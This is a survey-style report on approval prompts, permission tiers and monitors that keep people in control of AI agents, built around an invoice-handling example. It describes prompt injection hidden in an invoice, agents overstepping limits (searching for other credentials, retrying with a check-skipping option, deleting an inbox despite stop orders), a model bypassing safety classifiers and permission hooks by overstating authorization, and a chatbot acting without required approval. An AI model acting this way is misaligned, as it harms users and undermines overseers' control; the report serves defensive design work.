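# Deliberate human friction as a safeguard when AI agents are given more authority

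## How an agent gains authority, and where a person is asked

An AI agent is a system that carries out a task by calling tools such as email, files, a browser or a payment service. It combines a language model, a program that produces text, with ordinary software that connects the model to the tools. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026), a survey of permission systems, uses much the same definition. An agent's authority is the set of actions it can carry out without further permission. Wider authority means fewer interruptions for the user but more damage when an action is wrong. Many products therefore add friction, which is effort or delay that a designer deliberately introduces to draw a person's attention to a decision. A familiar example is a confirmation box that appears before the agent deletes a folder.

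### From request to action

A language model can only write text, so to send an email it has to write a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and fills in its inputs. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes the sequence in its developer guide *How tool use works*. The developer gives the model a list of tools and describes the inputs each one takes. When a user's task needs a tool, the model returns a request, such as one to send a certain text to a certain address. The developer's software reads the request, runs the operation and passes the result back to the model, which then makes another request or finishes with an answer. A long task repeats this loop many times, and one reply from the model can contain several requests.

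In every round, the agent's action is only a request until the surrounding software runs it. Friction for agents depends on this interval, when the software can run the request, refuse it, or hold it until a person answers.

It matters who controls the gap between an agent's request and the resulting action. In Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, the software, not the model, enforces the permission rules. Anthropic explains that written instructions shape what the model tries to do but don't change what the program allows. On this account, typing "Never pay anyone without asking me" into a chat is a weaker safeguard than a rule in the software that makes the payment. Where a tool runs also matters. Anthropic runs some tools, such as web search, on its own servers, where one request from a developer's application can set off several searches before a reply comes back. The application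 usually learns of those searches after they have run, too late to hold them for approval.

### An agent that handles invoices

In an imaginary small firm, the bookkeeper hands the invoices over to an agent in three stages. At the reading stage, the agent can search the firm's mailbox and open attachments, and it lists what the firm owes and when each payment is due. At the sending stage, it can also send documents, such as invoices to customers, reminders, or a copy of a contract to a supplier who wants one. At the payment stage, it can move money out of the firm's account.

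If the agent makes a mistake at the reading stage, the bookkeeper gets a wrong list, which she can correct. At the sending stage, a mistake puts one customer's papers in another customer's inbox, and there is no reliable way to get them back. A wrong payment may be recoverable if somebody notices quickly and the bank cooperates.

A permission granted at one stage can also make an earlier one more useful to an attacker. An agent that can read the mailbox but cannot send anything cannot leak what it reads. Once it can send, it can leak everything in the mailbox, including years of old mail that the bookkeeper opened to it when reading was all it could do.

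### Four ways to widen authority

Suppose the agent needs approval to email a reminder to a customer. The bookkeeper can give a single approval, which covers only that message. She can give a permission for the session, which covers all messages of that kind until the session ends. She can create a standing permission, a rule such as "always allow" that approves future requests until somebody removes it. Or she can switch the agent into a mode that turns off prompts, which also approves kinds of requests she has never seen.

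Products put these choices very close together. When Claude Code needs approval to run a project's tests, its prompt offers four answers: yes, yes without asking again for commands of that form, yes with a switch to another permission mode, and no. For file changes, "don't ask again" lasts until the end of the session. For shell commands, which are typed instructions to the operating system, Claude Code saves a rule that also applies to later sessions in the same project. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, lets users approve an action once or approve that type of action for the session, according to OpenAI (2026). Some of the research proposals that Michael and Roesner surveyed borrow the options "Always", "Once" and "Never" from mobile phones.

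Both companies also let users work without prompts. Claude Code's bypassPermissions mode runs almost everything immediately, though by default it still stops before a few actions, such as a command that would delete the user's home directory. Under Codex's "never" approval policy, the agent doesn't ask for approval, but it can still be confined to a sandbox, a technical boundary that limits which files and networks it can reach. OpenAI reserves the term "full access" for the combination of no prompts and no sandbox. Approval prompts and limits on the agent's reach are separate settings, so a cautious user might relax one while keeping the other strict.

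Automated review is a middle option between prompting a person for most actions and prompting for almost none. A model takes the person's place and allows or blocks each proposed action. Current versions of Claude Code start interactive sessions in "auto mode", where a second model reviews the actions that carry some risk. Claude Code still prompts the user in some cases, such as when the user's own rule requires it or after the reviewing model has blocked three actions in a row.

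An agent's authority can also depend on the mode it runs in. When Michael and Roesner tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026, ChatGPT's ordinary chat required approval for every action that fell under a permission, and they found no way to give approval in advance. ChatGPT's agent mode, which operates a remote browser, had no such permissions for the browser and opened Gmail without asking for approval.

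### What can go wrong

Friction might stop four sources of harm, and they call for different things from the person who is reviewing.

The simplest error an agent can make is an honest mistake about the facts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* draws on an internal log of such incidents. In one, a user asked the agent to "cancel my job", meaning a task on a shared group of computers. The agent looked for the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, although it could have belonged to someone else. An invoice agent makes the same kind of error when it pays Miller Ltd for work that Miller & Sons did. A reviewer can catch the invoice error if the request shows the payee and she remembers which company did the work.

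Overreach is an action by the agent that goes beyond what the user asked for, though the agent may have understood the goal. In Anthropic's log, one agent ran into a login error and began to search configuration files for other credentials. Another agent, whose software release had failed a safety check, tried again with an option that skips the check. OpenAI's explanation is that an agent optimized to complete the task is under pressure to treat an approval boundary as one more obstacle. An invoice agent told to "sort out the overdue bills" might pay all of them, including the one the firm is disputing. Overreach is harder to spot than a plain error because each step looks like sensible problem-solving and the reviewer has to compare it with what she originally wanted.

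In a prompt injection attack, an attacker hides instructions in a web page, file or message that the agent reads, diverting it from the user's task. Language models in general are vulnerable because they receive instructions and data in the same stream of text and cannot reliably tell them apart. For example, an attacker could email the firm an invoice with a hidden instruction, in white text on a white background, to forward the customer list to an outside address. The attacker needs only the firm's email address, not a password, because the invoice agent's job includes opening attachments from strangers.

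The remaining source is an agent that steers its user by presenting a request in a way that brings about approval. There is less evidence for this source. Anthropic's engineers reasoned that an agent could give their automated reviewer persuasive rationalizations, for example that the user had implicitly approved the action earlier, so they remove the agent's messages and its descriptions of its tool calls before the reviewing model judges those calls. A human reviewer gets no such filter. The Claude Code prompt for running tests displays "Run the test suite" along with the command, and a person in a hurry will presumably read that description instead of the command.

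An agent that is simply wrong but explains itself fluently can steer a person just as an agent with a hidden aim can. Anthropic treats a model with its own goals as a separate category, and wrote in its account of auto mode that it did not see this in practice. Academic designers have mostly set the possibility aside. Of the 21 proposed permission systems in Michael and Roesner's survey, six define no threat model (a statement of whom or what the system should guard against), and most of the others assume the agent is benign but fallible.

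### Three forms of friction

A confirmation dialog pauses the agent until a person approves or refuses a proposed action. For a payment, it might show the payee, the amount and the account number. The dialog is meant to confirm that the person noticed the proposed action, but a response proves only that somebody pressed a key while the dialog was on the screen. Much of the difficulty with these dialogs arises because people can respond without noticing what they show.

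Step-up authentication requires fresh or stronger proof of identity, such as a fingerprint or a new login, before a riskier action. It is meant to establish that the right person is present. *OAuth 2.0 Step Up Authentication Challenge Protocol* (Bertocci and Campbell, 2023) describes an internet standard for this. An online service can refuse a request because the login behind it is too old or too weak, and specify what kind of login it would accept. The user then logs in again and the program repeats the request. One example in the paper is a shop that requires stronger proof when a purchase exceeds a certain threshold. The same check suits the invoice agent's payments. Requiring a new login for any transfer above €1,000 gives a bank some protection against a colleague at an unlocked computer, and against an agent still using the bookkeeper's login from that morning. It doesn't protect against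 the confusion over Miller, because the bookkeeper can prove who she is and still approve the wrong payment.

A risk acknowledgement is a statement, checkbox or button meant to establish that a person accepts the consequences of a stated risk before a permission is widened. The first time someone starts an interactive Claude Code session with bypassPermissions enabled, they see a warning with a prompt to accept responsibility for actions taken without permission checks. If they decline, the program closes. If they accept, it records the answer and skips the warning in later sessions. This consent is odd compared with the other two forms because the person gives it before seeing any particular action, and one answer may cover thousands.

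At the payment stage, the firm could reasonably use all three: an acknowledgement when the bookkeeper turns payments on, a dialog for each payment, and a fresh login for payments above the limit.

### Approval rate and catch rate

Two easily confused numbers describe how people answer approval requests. The approval rate is the share of all requests, safe or dangerous, that people approve. The catch rate is the share of dangerous requests that they refuse.

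Suppose the invoice agent makes 100 requests, of which 98 are safe and two are dangerous. Three reviewers might answer them as follows.

| Reviewer | Safe requests approved | Dangerous requests refused | Approval rate | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no errors | 98 of 98 | 2 of 2 | 98% | 100% |
| Approves everything | 98 of 98 | 0 of 2 | 100% | 0% |
| Refuses two safe requests, approves both dangerous ones | 96 of 98 | 0 of 2 | 98% | 0% |

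The flawless reviewer and the one who gets every difficult case wrong have the same approval rate. In general, if *d* is the share of requests that are dangerous, *c* the catch rate, and *f* the share of safe requests that the reviewer wrongly refuses, then

approval rate = (1 − *d*)(1 − *f*) + *d*(1 − *c*).

If 2% of requests are dangerous (*d* = 2%) and the reviewer refuses no safe ones, the approval rate is 98% for a perfect reviewer and 100% for one who never looks. These rates differ by only two percentage points, so a few mistaken refusals are enough to obscure the difference. If half of the requests were dangerous, the same 98% approval rate would mean that the reviewer caught at most 4% of the dangerous ones.

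A high approval rate is weak evidence of carelessness when nobody knows how many of the requests deserved refusal. For example, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts, but acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. To measure how often people catch dangerous requests, researchers need requests they already know are dangerous, and the practical way to get enough of them is to plant them.

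## Choosing which actions must wait for a person

If 98 of the invoice agent's 100 requests are safe, a dialog for every request interrupts the bookkeeper 98 times unnecessarily. A designer would like to remove most of those interruptions and keep the two for dangerous requests, but the software has to select which actions need approval before anybody knows which are dangerous. It can require approval for every action, only at the end of the task, or only for certain kinds of action, or it can let the model determine when a person should decide.

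An agent that asks a person to approve every action takes up that person's time and attention. AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, warns in *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* that reviewers who see every action regardless of risk grow tired and start approving without checking. Asking only at the end avoids both problems, and it works for a task like listing unpaid bills, where the bookkeeper can correct the finished list. It can't prevent a wrong payment, because by then the money has left the account.

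### Spacing checks to save time

Between these extremes, a system can pause the agent at a few points during a task. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) worked out where those points should go.

They began by watching eight people supervise commercial agents through five tasks, including booking a hotel and copying invoices into a spreadsheet. When a result looked wrong, people nearly always followed the same cycle. They confirmed the problem by comparing the final screen with what they had asked for, diagnosed it by reading the agent's steps from the start until they found the first bad one, then corrected the agent and waited while it redid everything from that step on. An early error meant more rework because the agent had built the rest of its work on it. Seven of the eight disliked having to wait until the end, but checking every step had little appeal either,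 and one participant would rather have done the task without the agent.

The researchers' model assigns a time to each part of this cycle and a probability of success to each of the agent's steps. Suppose the user has verified the work up to step *i* and the next check comes at step *j*. The expected time from there to the end of the task is

*T*(*i*, *j*) = *C* + *P*₀ × *V*(*j*) + Σ *P*ₘ × [*D*ₘ + *K*ₘ + *R*ₘ + *V*(*m* − 1)]

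where the sum runs over every step *m* from *i* + 1 to *j*. *C* is the time the check takes. *P*₀ is the probability that every step since the last check went right. In that case the user carries on from step *j*, and *V*(*j*) is the shortest expected time from there to the end. *P*ₘ is the probability that the first error happened at step *m*. The user then inspects the steps up to *m* (*D*ₘ), tells the agent what to fix (*K*ₘ) and waits while it redoes steps *m* to *j* (*R*ₘ). Only the steps before *m* now count as verified, so the time still to come is *V*(*m* − 1). A program can find the quickest schedule by starting at the last step, where there is always a check, and working backwards.

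An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time will complete a ten-step task without an error only 35% of the time. In a simulation of image editing, Zhou and colleagues used timings of ten seconds for a check, three to inspect a step and ten to redo one. With those timings, the formula gives an expected 126 seconds if the user checks every step, 96 if they check only at the end, and 73 if they check at step five and again at the end. These figures leave out the agent's first run and the time spent explaining corrections, which on average are the same for every schedule.

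To test the model, the researchers had 48 people supervise a simulated agent that filled a shopping cart, edited images and played the cooking game Overcooked. Each person did each kind of task twice, once with the model's intermediate checks and once with a single check at the end. The intermediate checks cut the average task time by 13.54%, from 265 seconds to 229, and 39 of the 48 participants (81%) preferred them. They saved about 29% of the time when the error came early and about 2% when it came in the middle, but added 4.5% when it came late.

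This is good evidence that a few well-placed checks can save time when an agent makes frequent mistakes. It is weaker evidence about approvals in ordinary work. Six of each participant's seven trials contained an error, so people had good reason to look closely, whereas a bookkeeper might go weeks without seeing one. The researchers also set the agent's reliability at between 87.5% and 93% per step, based on runs of agents that newer ones now outperform. No participant tried checking every step, so the evidence against very frequent checks comes from simulations, in which both very few and very many checks took longer than the model's schedule.

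The model also minimizes time, not harm. It treats a wrong item in a shopping cart and a wrong payment as equally bad if they take equally long to correct, even though the firm may be unable to correct a payment. As the agent becomes more reliable, the model removes checks. For a 16-step task in which each step is 99% reliable, it keeps only the check at the end. If one of those steps is a payment, at least one run in a hundred sends a wrong payment before anyone checks. Zhou and colleagues recognize the problem and suggest that future work explore mandatory checks before high-stakes actions, whatever the agent's estimated accuracy. Their participants also wanted more checks on tasks they considered important, such as planning a trip, than on buying groceries, although agents often failed at the shopping.

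### Sorting actions by consequence

A tier system classifies actions first by the consequences of an error rather than its likelihood. As a baseline, AWS recommends letting the agent read without approval and requiring one reviewer to approve low-risk changes. Payments, deletions and messages to outsiders need stricter approval, which could involve several reviewers or a response given outside the system where the agent works.

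Two properties of an action matter here, the size of the possible damage and whether anybody can reverse it, and they don't always go together. A €12 payment may be hard to recover, but the firm will survive losing it. Renaming every customer file is a large change that a firm with last night's backup can undo. The case for making an agent wait is strongest when an action is both large and irreversible. The invoice agent's actions might fall into these tiers:

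| Tier | Actions | If one goes wrong | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Search the mailbox for invoices, open attachments, list the bills | The bookkeeper corrects the list | Nobody; the action runs |
| Changes inside the firm | Save a draft reminder, enter an invoice in the accounts | The bookkeeper edits the entry | The bookkeeper, perhaps for a whole batch |
| Hard to undo | Email a document to a customer, delete a message, pay a known supplier | The firm apologizes, searches for a copy or asks for its money back | The bookkeeper, one action at a time |
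| Hard to undo and out of the ordinary | Pay a new supplier or a changed account number, delete messages in bulk | The firm may lose the money or the records | A second person, or the bookkeeper on a device the agent cannot write to |

The top row is less safe than it looks. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, classifies agents' tools by the type of action, the sensitivity of the data, and whether the action affects other people, money or the physical world. Opening a bank statement is only reading, but the data is sensitive. An agent that can send email can also leak what it reads, so the bookkeeper could reasonably move payroll messages to a stricter tier when she lets it send email.

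Circumstances can also change an action's tier. AWS suggests combining the kind of action with signals about the request, such as its frequency, the time of day and recent anomalies. Without such signals, a rule can miss a large action split into smaller ones. If payments above €1,000 need a second person, an agent that pays a €1,900 bill in two halves stays under the limit, intentionally or not. A limit on the daily total would catch this.

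AWS advises against relying on a language model to assign each request to a tier if the model reads the same untrusted material as the agent. An attacker who can hide a payment instruction in an invoice can also hide a sentence describing the payment as a routine correction. AWS therefore recommends that fixed rules determine the final tier, with a model's assessment as an optional input.

Fixed rules can also fail, because a tool's name doesn't always reveal what it does. Yan had a language model label 100 tools it had not seen before, deliberately including ambiguous and high-stakes ones. The model agreed with human annotators about the main action for 90% of them, and across the full set of 120 tools it did better than keyword matching and two other simple methods. A sensible compromise might be for a model to propose a label when the firm first connects a tool, for a person to check it,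 and for fixed rules to apply it from then on. The labelling model would never receive the invoices, though a dishonest tool supplier could still write a misleading description.

The designer also has to decide what happens when nobody answers. AWS recommends a time limit, a backup reviewer, and a safe default, which usually means blocking the action. If the bookkeeper is on holiday, a blocked payment may cost the firm a late fee, but that is normally cheaper than paying the wrong account.

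### Leaving the decision to the model

The main argument for letting the model decide when to involve a person is that rules written in advance will miss some cases where a question would help. For example, a rule that checks amounts and known suppliers could approve a payment to Miller Ltd when Miller & Sons did the work. A model that has read the correspondence might notice the mismatch and ask.

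Developers can adjust how readily an agent asks questions, and they can make it ask too often or too rarely. OpenAI's developer guide describes GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, as more likely to ask a question when the answer could materially change the result. The company adds that Astra may therefore stop when the user expects it to make reasonable assumptions and continue. The developer site Tenten describes a partial remedy in Codex, where Astra can ask a question while continuing work that doesn't depend on the answer. If no answer comes, it may fill routine gaps with assumptions but waits on consequential choices, which it still has to identify itself.

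To find out whether an agent asks when it should, a tester would need to measure how often it asks before actions that need a person's decision and how often it asks before actions that don't. Neither rate means much alone. For example, an agent that asks about everything gets a perfect score on the first. As with catch rates, the tester has to know in advance which actions need a person's decision.

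OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's safety report on the model, describes tests in realistic browsing and office environments. Astra was significantly less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to take potentially destructive actions such as unauthorized transactions or actions that lose data. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks, Astra drew roughly half as many flags as Sol for the more serious kinds of misaligned behavior.

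These improvements are real, but they don't show how often the model asks. An agent can avoid an unauthorized payment by asking first, by refusing, or by never reaching the payment step, and the bookkeeper needs it to ask if her bills are to be paid on time. OpenAI cautions that an absence of failures in its alignment tests doesn't establish reliability in other settings, partly because models can recognize that they are being tested.

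While monitoring its own staff's use of its Mythos 5.1 model, Anthropic found rare cases in which the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission hooks (software checks that run before a tool call), sometimes by overstating what the user had authorized. In very rare cases, it started subordinate agents with their permission checks switched off. These cases made up less than 0.01% of the monitored completions (individual outputs from the model), and in them the model was trying to finish the user's task, not to pursue a goal of its own. The low rate is only partly reassuring, because most completions probably never run into a broken hook, and the rate among those that do could be far higher.

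### An instruction and an enforced stop

A user can also try telling the model when to ask. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who directs alignment and safety research at Meta's superintelligence lab, connected an agent called OpenClaw to her email. She asked it to suggest which messages to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to." It began deleting her inbox anyway.

Willison (2026) reproduces Yue's account on his weblog and describes her screenshot. The same instruction had worked well on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the agent's software condenses earlier parts of a conversation to make room for more, and her instruction was lost. The agent began trashing everything older than February 15 that wasn't on a list of messages to keep. Yue wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01 p.m., "Stop don't do anything" a minute later,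 and "STOP OPENCLAW" a minute after that, but the agent kept going. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer that hosted it. Ahmed (2026), in *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’*, reports that Yue called it a "rookie mistake".

Yue blames compaction, but her rule could have failed without it. The rule was only an instruction, which the model could have misread even if it had stayed in the model's context. Her orders to stop had the same weakness because they were also messages that the model could ignore. Yan also points out that once an agent is running, a person may step in too late.

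With an enforced stop, the agent's request to delete a message goes to software that holds it until Yue approves. The size of the inbox no longer matters, because the rule isn't part of the text that gets condensed. If she is away from her phone, no mail is deleted.

However, an enforced stop has to cover every route to the same result. According to the description of Yue's screenshot, OpenClaw was deleting mail by running typed commands on her computer. A rule that held requests to a "delete email" tool for approval would have missed those commands. A login that could read mail but not delete it would have been safer, because the mail service would block deletions whatever route the agent took. Similarly, a stop button should end the agent's process or cut off its access without depending on the model to stop itself.

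Instructions are still useful for requests that are hard to turn into rules, such as "be gentle with customers who are having a bad year." The model will probably follow them most of the time, and a lapse does limited damage. The firm needs software to enforce the limits on payments and deletions.

### How proposals and products handle permissions

Even a limit in software can differ from what the user had in mind, because the system has to turn her wishes into a check on each action. In their review of 21 proposals and five commercial agents, Michael and Roesner divide this process into three stages. Specification is how the user expresses a policy, derivation is how the system turns it into an internal rule, and enforcement is how the system detects violations while the agent works. For example, the bookkeeper might type "ask me before paying anyone new", and the system might derive a rule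 that holds any payment to a name missing from the supplier list. If an attacker changes a known supplier's account number, enforcement works as designed but the payment still passes, because the derived rule is narrower than what she meant.

In six of the proposals, users write policies in ordinary language. Others offer fixed choices, let users label data as public or private, or accept structured rules, and one lets users write code. Five predict a policy from context, typically including the request, instead of taking one from the user. Some systems use the user's policy as written, while others have a model translate it first, which adds another chance of error.

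At the enforcement stage, twelve of the 21 proposals use deterministic checks, so the outcome doesn't depend on a model's judgment. Three of those twelve rely at least partly on asking the user. Most of the others use a model, either to judge actions directly or to write the code that checks them.

Michael and Roesner identify three aims that recur in this literature: little work for the user, precisely defined policies, and deterministic enforcement. None of the 21 proposals fully achieves all three. The aims partly conflict, since ordinary language is easy to write but imprecise, and precise rules are tedious to write. Michael and Roesner still think achieving all three is technically possible.

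The commercial agents tended toward one of two extremes. Four of the five relied at least some of the time on frequent prompts, which give users control but interrupt them often. When the agents did not prompt, they tended to use automated review that users could not inspect and often could not adjust. The sample covers products from only two companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, and the researchers had to infer the agents' internal workings from the outside.

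Their most striking example is the Claude chatbot, which lets users set each permission to "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked". With creating email drafts set to "Needs approval", Claude created a draft without asking, and the browser's log recorded that the action required no approval. When the researchers asked why, Claude replied that it had inferred permission from their request. They reproduced the behavior at least three times in June and July 2026 and reported it to Anthropic. A draft is easy to delete, and many tier systems would let an agent create one freely, but here the software did not always enforce the approval setting the user had chosen. Users who wanted to be sure that Claude would not create a draft without approval had to remove its access to the tool.

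Automated review was more transparent in Codex, where it is off by default and has its own setting. But when a user switches it on, it applies to every tool in the session. A bookkeeper could not have a model approve the agent's routine changes to her files while she decided on payments herself.

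## What a confirmation dialog shows and what the approval covers

When the software holds a request, the bookkeeper can judge it only by what she sees. The dialog can draw on the tool call and its arguments, which are the values the model fills in. For an email, these might be the recipient, the text and an attachment. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of a standard for connecting models to tools, recommends that applications show these inputs before sending the call, to avoid leaking data, and ask the user to confirm sensitive operations. Developers aren't required to follow either recommendation and can design the dialog as they like. However, applications must treat a tool supplier's notes on how the tool behaves as untrusted unless they trust the supplier's server.

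A confirmation dialog that shows only an action's arguments leaves out much of what people want to know. According to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview and survey study of software practitioners, users also care whether the action matches what they wanted, whether they can undo it, and whether they can work out afterwards what happened. AWS warns that review becomes a formality when the reviewer sees the proposed action without the data sources or potential consequences.

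Suppose the invoice agent wants to email a file to the firm's outside auditor. A full dialog would have five parts:

| Part | What the bookkeeper might see | What it helps her judge |
|---|---|---|
| Original limit | Her own instruction: "summary totals only" | What she allowed |
| Exact action | Send email, to the auditor's address, with report.csv attached | What will happen if she approves |
| Consequence | The auditor will receive a file made from individual invoice entries | Whether the step breaks her limit |
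| Evidence | The recorded steps in which the agent copied the entries and wrote the file | Whether the stated consequence is true |
| Choices | Approve, edit or refuse | What she can do about it |

### A permitted step in a forbidden task

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send only summary totals to the auditor. A prompt injection in a vendor's note causes the agent to fill report.csv with individual invoice entries. The agent then requests approval to email that file to the auditor. The user has allowed the agent to send email, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file name is unremarkable.

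A careful reviewer who sees only this request will probably approve it. The request is dangerous because of where the agent got the attachment several steps earlier. Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative violation. A local violation, such as a transfer to a prohibited recipient, can be recognized from the call and its arguments alone. Putting outgoing email in a strict tier doesn't help much with cumulative violations, because the bookkeeper sees a dialog but still has no reason to refuse.

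### Prompts that hide the effect of a command

The text of a shell command may also reveal little about what it does to a person's files. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), Zhong, Liao and colleagues analyzed 290 public reports of agents misusing their access to files, dating from February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 158 described confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated an attack, and 83 described a weakness without demonstrated impact.

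Problems with user review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports. Actions ran with automatic approval in 80 and the prompt was uninformative in 31, with some reports involving both. One uninformative prompt was a request to run "python3 setup.py". The command is short and looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the script to run. Too much detail can also make a command's effect hard to see. When a user asked Codex to replace one word in a file, it requested approval for a dense line of shell script that checked for the file, made the replacement and searched for the result.

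These counts don't measure how often approvals go wrong, because people publish reports about lost files but rarely about sessions where nothing happened. But they suggest a limit to what better wording can achieve. About 11% of the reports involved uninformative prompts, while 218 involved failures in the agent's surrounding software. However, Zhong and colleagues argue that frequent and uninformative prompts also lead people to approve everything.

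The YoloFS system lets the user review the effects of an agent's commands instead of the commands themselves. It holds the agent's changes in a staging area and leaves the original files alone until the user accepts the result. The user sees which files the agent added, modified, deleted or renamed. Reading a secret can't be undone, so YoloFS asks before the agent opens a sensitive file and names the file in the question.

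In 11 test tasks with hidden side effects, agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, the changes looked consistent with the task, but the user could still reject them. On 112 routine tasks, agents matched the usual 99% success rate while interrupting the user less often. These results strongly support staging changes to files. A bank transfer or an email can't be staged once it has left the firm, so the dialog has to describe the consequence beforehand.

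### The Cumulative Consent Ledger

Hossain and colleagues designed such a dialog, the Cumulative Consent Ledger. It quotes the user's original limit word for word. Below that, it lists the tool, file and recipient of the pending action, taken from a software record instead of the agent's description. Just above the buttons, the dialog states that the agent built the attachment from raw invoice rows and that approval would send it to the auditor. The reviewer can open the recorded events behind this statement. The dialog doesn't label the action a violation, so she still has to compare the action with her limit.

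To produce the statement, a monitor has to know where the file came from. It records every tool call with its arguments and effects, and tracks the lineage of each file, meaning the sources from which the file descends. If an agent writes a new file *z*′ after reading inputs *z*₁ to *z*ₖ, the monitor applies the rule

*L*(*z*′) ⊇ *L*(*z*₁) ∪ … ∪ *L*(*z*ₖ)

where *L*(*z*) is the set of sources recorded for *z*. In words, the new file inherits the sources of everything that went into it. Copying the rows into a second file and renaming it therefore doesn't hide their origin. The rule is cautious, because a file can inherit a source that contributed nothing to its text. Lineage also can't settle the auditor case alone. An honest file of totals descends from the same invoice rows, so the monitor has to check how the agent derived the file, and compare that with the user's limit.

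The monitor returns "unknown" when the recorded history is incomplete, "violation" when the action would break the user's limit, and "allowed" otherwise. The "unknown" verdict lets a dialog show the reviewer that part of the file's history is missing. Without it, the monitor would have to treat missing evidence as either safe or dangerous.

### Four dialogs compared

To test the design, Hossain and colleagues recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and gave each volunteer one of four interfaces. Every participant judged 12 proposed actions, six legitimate and six malicious, for a total of 960 decisions. Each successive interface showed more information than the one before, except the ledger, which contained the same facts as the chronological log in a different arrangement.

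| Interface | What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional prompt | A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact action | The description and the tool's arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Chronological log | Also the user's limit and all earlier events in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
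| Ledger | The same facts as the log, organized around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Reviewers refused 45.0% of the dangerous requests with the conventional prompt and 75.8% with the ledger. Almost three quarters of that gain came from adding information rather than reorganizing it. The log added the user's limit and the event history at the same time, so the study can't separate their effects.

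The ledger's own contribution is less certain. Participants approved 29 of 120 unsafe requests with the ledger and 39 of 120 with the log. After adjusting for differences between people, scenarios and the order of the trials, the researchers estimated that the ledger reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points. The 95% credible interval, the range that contains the true difference with 95% probability under their model, runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. Better organization may therefore help considerably, but this study doesn't prove that it does. The evidence that the ledger saves time is slightly firmer. It saved an estimated 5.4 seconds per decision over the log, with an interval from 0.1 to 11.0 seconds.

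The ledger made no difference for violations that depended on a link across several steps. Participants approved seven of 30 with either interface. The researchers suspect that one sentence may compress such a chain too much, and suggest a small diagram or a step-by-step derivation.

Showing more evidence also blocks and delays more legitimate work. If the bookkeeper performed like these volunteers on 98 safe requests and two dangerous ones, she would refuse about eight safe requests and catch 0.9 dangerous ones on average with the conventional prompt. With the ledger, she would refuse about 14 and catch 1.5. At the median pace, 100 decisions would take 55 minutes with the ledger instead of 27. The added protection could justify the extra refusals and time for payments but not for draft reminders.

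The calculation is only illustrative, because half the requests in the study were malicious. Hossain and colleagues expect habituation, in which a person responds less to a repeated signal, to become the main risk when violations are rare.

### How well the monitor finds violations

The volunteers' results depend on consequence statements that the researchers assumed were correct. In use, the monitor has to identify the consequences itself, so the researchers tested it separately. At 120 scripted points where an agent was about to commit a violation, the monitor raised 107 correct alerts (89.2%), missed seven violations and returned "unknown" for six. It detected 38 of the 40 local violations and 69 of the 80 cumulative ones. At 120 matching benign points, it raised five false alerts and returned "unknown" twice.

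The researchers then removed parts of the monitor to see which ones mattered. It detected 48 of the 80 cumulative violations without the lineage links, and only 16 without its accumulated record of earlier steps. When it stopped comparing actions with the user's limit, it detected 30, and false alerts rose from five to 15. A general warning that an action is sensitive therefore works less well than checking the action against the user's own restriction.

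The monitor can also act as a gate that blocks violations and unknowns without asking anyone. The researchers tried this with two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. In 120 malicious runs per model, the number with an unauthorized effect fell from 52 to six for Llama and from 58 to seven for Qwen. Each model also completed four fewer of its 120 benign runs.

These good results depended on a complete record of what the agent did. When the researchers withheld part of it, the monitor detected only 51 of the 80 cumulative violations, and blocking every unknown cut benign completion to 76.7%. A small firm whose mail, accounts and bank come from different suppliers may well have a similarly incomplete record. Hossain and colleagues suggest letting the gate handle clear cases and sending unknowns to a person, along with a note of what evidence is missing. That seems a sensible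 use of the bookkeeper's time, although she would still not be told about violations the monitor mistook for allowed actions.

### Clearer evidence and false confidence

A good summary can make people more certain without making them more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. Participants reviewed the work of Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser and displays a trace of its steps with screenshots.

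In the first study, people used the ordinary trace while the agent worked. One task was to calculate how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium, and ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. Most often, the agent had failed to find the youth price and had estimated it instead. Only half of the affected participants noticed the estimate.

The second study compared three summaries of finished tasks. Participants recognized 39% of the wrong answers as wrong with a flowchart of the agent's process, 52% with a text linked to screenshots, and 65% with a checklist of requirements and assumptions. Each summary came with different tasks, so the ranking is tentative. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable. A sensible plan is easy to check and reassuring to read, but it is weak evidence that the agent carried out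 each step correctly.

For the third study, the researchers linked the checklist to the full trace and compared this display with the ordinary one. Participants who correctly identified a wrong answer took 230 seconds on average, down from 271. The standardized difference (Hedges' *g*, where 0.5 counts as medium and 0.8 as large) was −0.65. Overall accuracy rose from 72.9% to 77.1%, a difference of 0.18 on the same scale, which the researchers don't consider meaningful. Judging by the published averages, participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with either display, and the entire gain came from two correct answers that they had mistakenly rejected with the ordinary trace.

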